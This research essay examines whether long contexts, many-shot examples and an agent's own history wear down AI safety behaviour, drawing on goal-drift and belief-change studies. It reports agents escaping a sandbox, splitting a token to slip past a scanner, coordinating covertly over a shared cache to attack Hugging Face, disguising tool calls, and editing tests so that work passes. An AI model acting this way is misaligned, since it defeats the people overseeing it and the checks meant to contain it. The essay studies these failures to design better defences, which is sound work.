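Harmful examples and length probably both have an effect, but the evidence for each comes from different conditions. Up to about 64,000 tokens, with an ordinary instruction, the content of the examples matters most. Adding harmful examples raises the success rate, while adding harmless ones barely changes it or lowers it. Most many-shot experiments fall in this range, so length alone poorly explains their results.

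Several models begin to malfunction from about 100,000 tokens, and their refusals become erratic too. The advertised context window doesn't predict when this happens. Kim and colleagues saw the largest jumps as models reached their 128,000-token limit, but Grok 4 Fast collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at no more than 5% of its 2-million-token window. Length also doesn't reliably make models more compliant, since GPT-4.1-nano refused more, Grok refused less and GPT-5 didn't change.

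When a prompt contains a malicious instruction, a few hundred tokens of filler could be enough to reduce Llama's refusals. That is too little text for the effect to be a failure of long-context processing, and harmless filler gives the model no evidence that it is playing a harmful assistant. The effect is better treated as a vulnerability to the malicious instruction that nearby text can increase.

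Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The models of late 2026 lack published tests that separate the effect of content from that of length at several hundred thousand tokens, so the range where each effect dominates may have changed.

### Varying content and length separately

A test could combine three numbers of harmful examples (0, 8 and 48) with three total lengths (10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 tokens) and use neutral text to fill the space. Forty-eight examples take about 8,200 tokens, so they fit into even the shortest prompt. The results could then be fitted with

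log odds of a harmful answer = b + g·n^s + c·L

where *n* is the number of harmful examples, L is the total length, and *b*, *g* and *s* have the same meaning as in the Bayesian account. If *c* is zero, length does nothing on its own. If *g* is zero, the examples do nothing beyond taking up space. A straight line in L couldn't describe a sudden collapse at some length, so the test would need more lengths wherever the results changed sharply. It would also have to check whether the two effects simply add up, because eight examples might matter more, or less, to a model that is already struggling with the length.

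The comparison would need some further controls:

- **Type of filler.** Essays, nonsense and harmless conversations had very different effects on the same model, so "neutral" can't mean only one of them.
- **Position.** Padding between the examples and the final request moves the examples further away, while padding before them leaves them close. Both arrangements belong in the test.
- **Ability.** The model should also do a harmless task at every length. If it fails, a change in its refusals shows little about its disposition.
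- **Instruction.** Every combination needs a run with an ordinary instruction, and any malicious one should be a separate condition.
- **Judging.** The judge should check whether a reply gives usable harmful help as well as whether it refuses.
- **Likelihood.** Kim and colleagues note that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as the context grows, so the probability of a fixed harmful answer can rise without any loss of safety. Tracking a matched refusal as well would show which of the two the model had come to favour.

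Running the same test on models with different window sizes would show whether refusals change at a particular number of tokens or at a particular share of the window.

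## Whether the effect reaches agents that run for a long time

An agent that has worked for several hours mostly reads its own earlier messages, its tool calls and their results. A many-shot prompt has much the same structure, except that an attacker invented the earlier replies. The effect might therefore reach agents that nobody is attacking.

The worry is that one lapse makes the next more likely. Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass a test, so at step 40 it edits the test instead. Its context now shows an assistant that edits tests, which would make a second edit slightly more likely and a third more likely still. The counterargument is that a well-trained agent behaves well in nearly all its steps, so its history should reinforce its training more the longer it runs.

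### Two histories of a hundred steps

The log odds model from the weak-prior view can represent both positions. In an example with invented numbers, an agent starts with log odds of −9.2 for harmful behaviour, a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Each bad step in its context adds 0.1, and each good step subtracts 0.1.

- **A forged history.** An attacker inserts 100 bad steps. The log odds rise to −9.2 + 10 = +0.8, a probability of about 69%.
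- **The agent's own history.** The agent takes 99 good steps and one bad one. The log odds fall to −9.2 − 9.9 + 0.1 = −19, about 1 in 180 million.

Based on these numbers, an agent would have to misbehave in more than half of its steps before its history began to counteract its training.

Equal weights favour the agent, though. In Bayesian terms, a bad step can count as little as a good one only if the safe and harmful characters behave almost identically, each lapsing about half the time. Suppose instead that the safe character lapses once in 1,000 steps and the harmful one once in 10. A bad step then adds ln(0.1/0.001) = 4.6 to the log odds, and a good step subtracts ln(0.999/0.9) = 0.10, so one lapse cancels about 44 good steps. A history of 99 good steps and one lapse leaves the log odds at about −15. But two lapses in the first two steps bring them to zero, or even odds, because no good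 steps have yet offset them.

If the model were an exact Bayesian learner and wrote all of its own context, there would also be a limit on how many runs could go wrong. By the martingale property, the learner's belief, averaged over many runs, would stay at its starting value of 1 in 10,000. If every run were stopped when the belief reached even odds, each stopped run would contribute at least a half to that average, so at most 2 runs in 10,000 could ever reach even odds, however long they went on.

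Real agents don't meet the assumptions behind this formula. Their steps aren't independent. An agent that adopts a bad plan at step 40 may spend the next fifty steps carrying it out, and the formula then counts that one decision as fifty pieces of evidence. It also overcounts good conduct, since ninety-nine routine file searches are weak evidence about what the agent will do when it finds a password.

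The formula also assumes that the model can tell a bad step from a good one. If the coding agent edits the test because it believes the test was wrong, its context appears to contain a success. The log odds of harmful behaviour then go down while the misconduct continues. An agent can repeat a mistake without taking on a different character, since it may treat the mistake as the way this job is done.

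Users, web pages and other agents also add text to an agent's context. The limit of 2 in 10,000 doesn't cover this text because it doesn't come from the model's own predictions. The order of the text matters too. A single refusal placed after the final question protected Llama far better than the same refusal at the start of the prompt, so a recent lapse may affect an agent more than a long record of good behavior earlier in its context.

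### Drift from an assigned goal

Experiments on goal drift come close to testing whether the effect reaches long-running agents. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm. The system message set a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions, and each step covered one quarter of trading with simulated tools. Every stock served either that goal or a rival one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing. The drift score is the share of the budget spent on stocks that serve the assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run, so shares of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.2.

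In one test, the agent spent 30 steps reading emails and news articles that argued for the rival goal but didn't order a change. Given only a plain statement of their assigned goal, all four models drifted. Their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when that goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Arike and colleagues then nearly eliminated the drift by adding two sentences to tell the agent that the assigned goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other.

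In a second test, the system message told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and to switch back when the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks afterwards in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Drift increased with the length of the phase, and came more from failing to sell old holdings than from making bad new purchases.

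To find out whether length caused this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift scores were mostly much lower, though Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift grew with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. They conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also a flawed measure of goals, because an agent that imitates gibberish can't call any tools and so gets the highest possible drift score without having taken up the rival goal.

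In a third variation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continued each other's histories. GPT-4o mini kept to the goal better after Sonnet's steps than after its own. Sonnet made some bad purchases after GPT-4o mini's steps, though it had made none after its own. Again, most individual differences were not significant, and a large gap between the two models remained in both directions. This fits the reply to the worry, because a capable agent's own record seems to have helped it.

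The design limits what the experiment can show about safety training in two ways. First, the agent's early steps were not lapses. It bought profitable stocks because the system message told it to, and the researchers resampled its replies until more than 95% of the portfolio matched that instruction. Second, the goal it later neglected also came from the system message. Arike and colleagues note that they tested only goals set by prompts, not goals acquired in training. The experiment therefore shows one part of the context overriding another part.

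### Taking over another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models from 2025. Under 30 steps of pressure, none of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations. They then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten more steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had been steady on their own, but they continued the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted better, though the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued it, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the system message explicitly said that the goal covered existing holdings as well as new money.

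The goal-switching test was harder when models inherited a history in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and ten more failing to switch back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to full adherence within ten steps. Most of the others put each new quarter's budget into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system message required the agent to use its whole budget. Another reading is that the models corrected their new purchases but didn't undo earlier ones, which is a milder fault than taking up the wrong goal.

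In the inherited history, simulated users praised the agent once it had drifted, so the newer models were presumably shown approval of the drift as well as the drift itself. All ten repetitions of the pressure test also started from the same GPT-4o mini run, and a different run might have been easier or harder to recover from.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories, because earlier research suggests that models may recognise and favour their own text. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the original system message to ask for low emissions and let the agent continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals. The reasoning version of Claude mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The experiment had no matching run with another model's history, so it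 doesn't show that a model's own history influences it more. Calling the failure drift may also be unreasonable, because an agent with 15 steps of approved work behind it could take the change for an error.

A model's obedience to the system message did not reliably predict its resistance to inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system message, Qwen3 followed the system message more often than Gemini or the standard Claude did, yet it was more prone to inherited drift. Training a model to rank its sources may therefore help less in long runs than in single conflicts, perhaps because a history shows a pattern without stating any instruction that the ranking could overrule.

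Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to go by medical need. Most models recovered from an inherited history, and only Qwen3 showed notable drift after the pressure test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Drift in this setting means treating the sickest patients first, which safety training would probably favour, so staying on the assigned goal isn't always the better behaviour.

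The experiments on histories so far differ in who wrote them and in what they competed with:

| Experiment | Who wrote the earlier steps | Were they misconduct? | What they competed with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many-shot jailbreak | An attacker | Yes | Safety training |
| Arike and colleagues, goal switching | The agent itself | No, the system message asked for them | A goal in the system message |
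| Menon and colleagues, inherited history | A weaker model | Yes | A goal in the system message |
| Menon and colleagues, rewritten goal | The agent itself | No, they followed the old goal | A new goal in the system message |

The case that the worry describes is missing from the table, namely an agent's own misconduct competing with a disposition that came from training.

### Arguments and reading that change a model's answers

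Some of the text that builds up in a long run contains only arguments or information, with no conduct for the model to copy. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them do another activity, and asked the question again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, and had GPT-5-mini judge which position each choice reflected.

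In the activities meant to change the model's answer, two models from different developers debated for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries that one model of the pair would answer and the other would refuse. After the debates, GPT-5 changed its stated answer 54.7% of the time and its choice of action 40.6% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. When the persuader relied on facts, GPT-5 changed its stated answer 72.7% of the time. Stated answers changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

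These figures count changes from answering a query to refusing it equally with the reverse, so they aren't jailbreak rates. Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals tended to persuade its partner that a query was harmful, so some of the changes must have been towards caution. But the debates do show that ten rounds of ordinary argument, without any forged replies, can reverse a model's stance on the kind of request that safety training addresses. Each model wrote half of the debate, so its context also included its own arguments for one side.

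The second set of activities wasn't meant to persuade. The models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, or researched the same subjects on the web, and then answered 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control. These are the percentages of answers and actions that changed:

| Model | Stated view, after reading | Stated view, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
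| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Some answers would change even if a researcher asked the same question twice. This noise seems small for GPT-5's stated views, which changed only 1.7% of the time after research. The table gives no similar limit on noise for the actions, which changed at least 8% of the time in every condition.

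After reading, the models' stated views moved towards the politics of the text. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the researchers lengthened the text from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, the shift came early or not at all, and the models already leaned progressive, which left less room to move. Geng and colleagues then masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. With 10 to 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still shifted 83% to 90% of the time on a selection of conservative texts and questions. So the overall slant of a long text seems to matter more than any particular fact in it. However, political opinions are easier to change than refusals, and developers may not have trained models to hold particular political opinions at all.

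### From narrow examples to broad misconduct

The worry would be more serious if one kind of lapse made other kinds more likely, as happened when models were trained on insecure code. In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2025) conclude that narrow examples in the context can make a model broadly misaligned without changing its weights.

This agrees with the many-shot finding that examples from several categories of harm can elicit harmful answers in a category not among them. It suggests that an agent that cheats on a test could become more likely to lie to the user. But the experimenter supplies the examples in such experiments, while an agent's own lapses usually come with an excuse, such as a broken tool or a deadline. An excuse makes a lapse weaker evidence of the agent's character, just as an explicit request for insecure code did in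 the insecure-code experiments.

### Two reports on agents in use

In the summer of 2026, developers began to publish accounts of long-running agents misbehaving. They mostly attribute the misbehavior to causes other than those of many-shot jailbreaking, though it can look like the same effect without an attacker.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model improved a method for training small language models and was told to post the results only to Slack. The project's own documentation, however, instructed contributors to post results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and published on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model,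 which then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran.

OpenAI attributes this to the model's persistence when it met obstacles that made earlier models give up. In the GitHub case, the model also failed to rank its sources, since it followed a document over the person who set the task. The company does not claim in either case that the model copied its own earlier misconduct.

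In the same report, OpenAI found that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", a rollout being one complete run of an agent. Training the model to remember them produced one that stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures for this. If the result holds up, it supports the coverage view, because training that included long runs improved behaviour in long runs. But the training corrected forgetting, which length alone could cause without any bad examples.

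In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a string of text called a flag. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

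The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could use the cache of a shared software repository as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. At first glance this looks like a strong case of context overriding training, because new agents read a long record of other copies of the model cheating and most of them joined in. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

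METR's account of the causes doesn't support that reading, or at least doesn't establish it:

- **The tasks.** The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that search led them to the message board. The cheating therefore began before the agents had read any of the messages.
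- **What the agents hoped to gain.** They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.
- **Requests from peers.** Agents on the board gave one another assignments, and the investigators found a general inclination to help "peers" even when an agent recognised that the work was out of scope and unethical. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.
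- **Habits formed earlier.** Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI has described agents doing so in training.

The last two points suggest that training contributed to the behaviour, rather than being overridden by context. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also did not compare agents that had read the board with otherwise identical agents that hadn't, which would have measured the influence of the messages. The jump to over 90% could equally reflect precedent or news that the attack now worked. The incident therefore shows that agents can go badly wrong together over several days, but not how much of this came from the text in their contexts.

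### Clearing, summarising, reminding and monitoring

Developers can change what a long-running agent reads, and the illustration helps to show what each change would do.

Clearing the context returns the log odds to their starting value of −9.2. They fall from +0.8 for the agent with 100 forged bad steps, but rise from −19 for the agent with 99 good steps of its own, because clearing removes the good record along with the lapse. On this model, clearing helps only if the record has pushed the log odds above their starting value. It also doesn't undo changes outside the context. Some of the ExploitGym agents tried to trigger a reset of their computing environment, which would have returned their memory to an earlier state, but their messages on the board would have remained for them to read again.

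Summarising a long history removes most of the examples but keeps their content in a short description. That should weaken any effect that depends on the number of examples. But the description can also make a repeated behaviour look approved. If the coding agent's summary reads "tests that block progress have been updated", the agent starts its next stretch of work with what looks like an approved method, when it might otherwise have recognised a lapse. A handover on the message board shows how this could happen. One agent passed notes on its cheating research to a newer agent with a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. However, both agents had the same impossible task, so the newer one might have cheated without the notes.

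Comparing agents that read full texts with agents that did their own research gives a rough test of how condensed context affects them. According to Geng and colleagues, the research agents collected excerpts and wrote short summaries, partly because copyright limits kept them from including whole documents. Their stated views changed less than after reading the full texts (10.8% against 27.2% for Grok 4), but their actions changed about as much (24.7% against 23.3%). Summaries may therefore reduce changes in what an agent says without reducing changes in what it does. The research agents also chose their own sources, so condensing was not the only difference between the two conditions.

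Restating the instructions is the easiest measure, and the goal-drift experiments suggest that it works when the agent has lost track of what it was asked to do. In the log odds model, a reminder that permanently subtracts 3 offsets 30 bad steps at 0.1 each, so it only delays the harmful behaviour. If a reminder works because it is recent, as the results on the position of refusals suggest, the software has to repeat it throughout the run. Reminders don't help when an agent knows the rule and breaks it anyway. The ExploitGym agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it.

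Monitoring a whole run doesn't change the context, but it limits how much misbehavior can build up there. OpenAI's monitor reviews the run as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user. This catches cases like the split token, where each action looks harmless in isolation. If the monitor stops the coding agent at its first edited test, the context never contains a second one. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases. It has also seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access, but that was only several weeks ago and access was limited.

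A monitor that is itself a language model reads the same history as the agent it watches. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, it gave a misleadingly mild account of an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description. The investigators also worried that reading so many transcripts of collusion might make the analysing model more likely to collude, although they saw no specific sign of it. The transcripts can also be false, and about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had successfully disguised. The disguises that the investigators noticed were small tests, and the investigators might have missed more elaborate ones. A monitor could avoid some of these problems by reading the run in separate pieces, but it would then miss patterns that appear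 only across the whole run.

### Branching a run at its first lapse

To test the worry directly, researchers would need an agent's own misconduct, a disposition that came from training, and a comparison that changes only the history. They could take a model that is reliably trained not to use credentials nobody gave it, run it on thousands of long simulated tasks with no filter, and save a copy of the context and the simulated computer immediately after each first violation. From each saved copy, they would continue several versions of the run for another 50 steps:

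| Version | The violation in the context | Its effects on the computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Left as it happened | Left in place |
| B | Replaced by a proper step of the same length | Undone |
| C | Replaced by a proper step of the same length | Left in place |
| D | Replaced by another model's violation | Left in place |

Because all four versions come from the same moment in the same task, a harder task or a weaker instruction can't explain a difference between them. If A leads to more violations than C, the record in the context acts as a precedent. If A and C match but both exceed B, the cause is the state of the computer, such as a password the agent can still reach. Comparing A and D would show whether a model's own lapses influence it more or less than somebody else's. Adding 4, 16 or 64 forged violations to further copies would place the agent's single lapse on the same curve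 as a many-shot attack.

The experiment would need few runs if the effect is large. Suppose the agent violates the rule once in 1,000 steps after a clean history and once in 100 after a lapse. Within 50 steps, about 5% of the runs that follow a clean history and 39% of the runs that follow a lapse would contain a violation. About 20 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect that difference. If a lapse only doubled the rate, the experiment would need about 500 runs of each.

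The researchers should also sort the saved copies by how many good steps came before the violation. If a violation at step 500 raises the rate of later violations less than one at step 5 does, the reply is right that good conduct protects an agent. If it raises the rate just as much, a long good record offers no protection, and an agent's risk grows the longer it runs.
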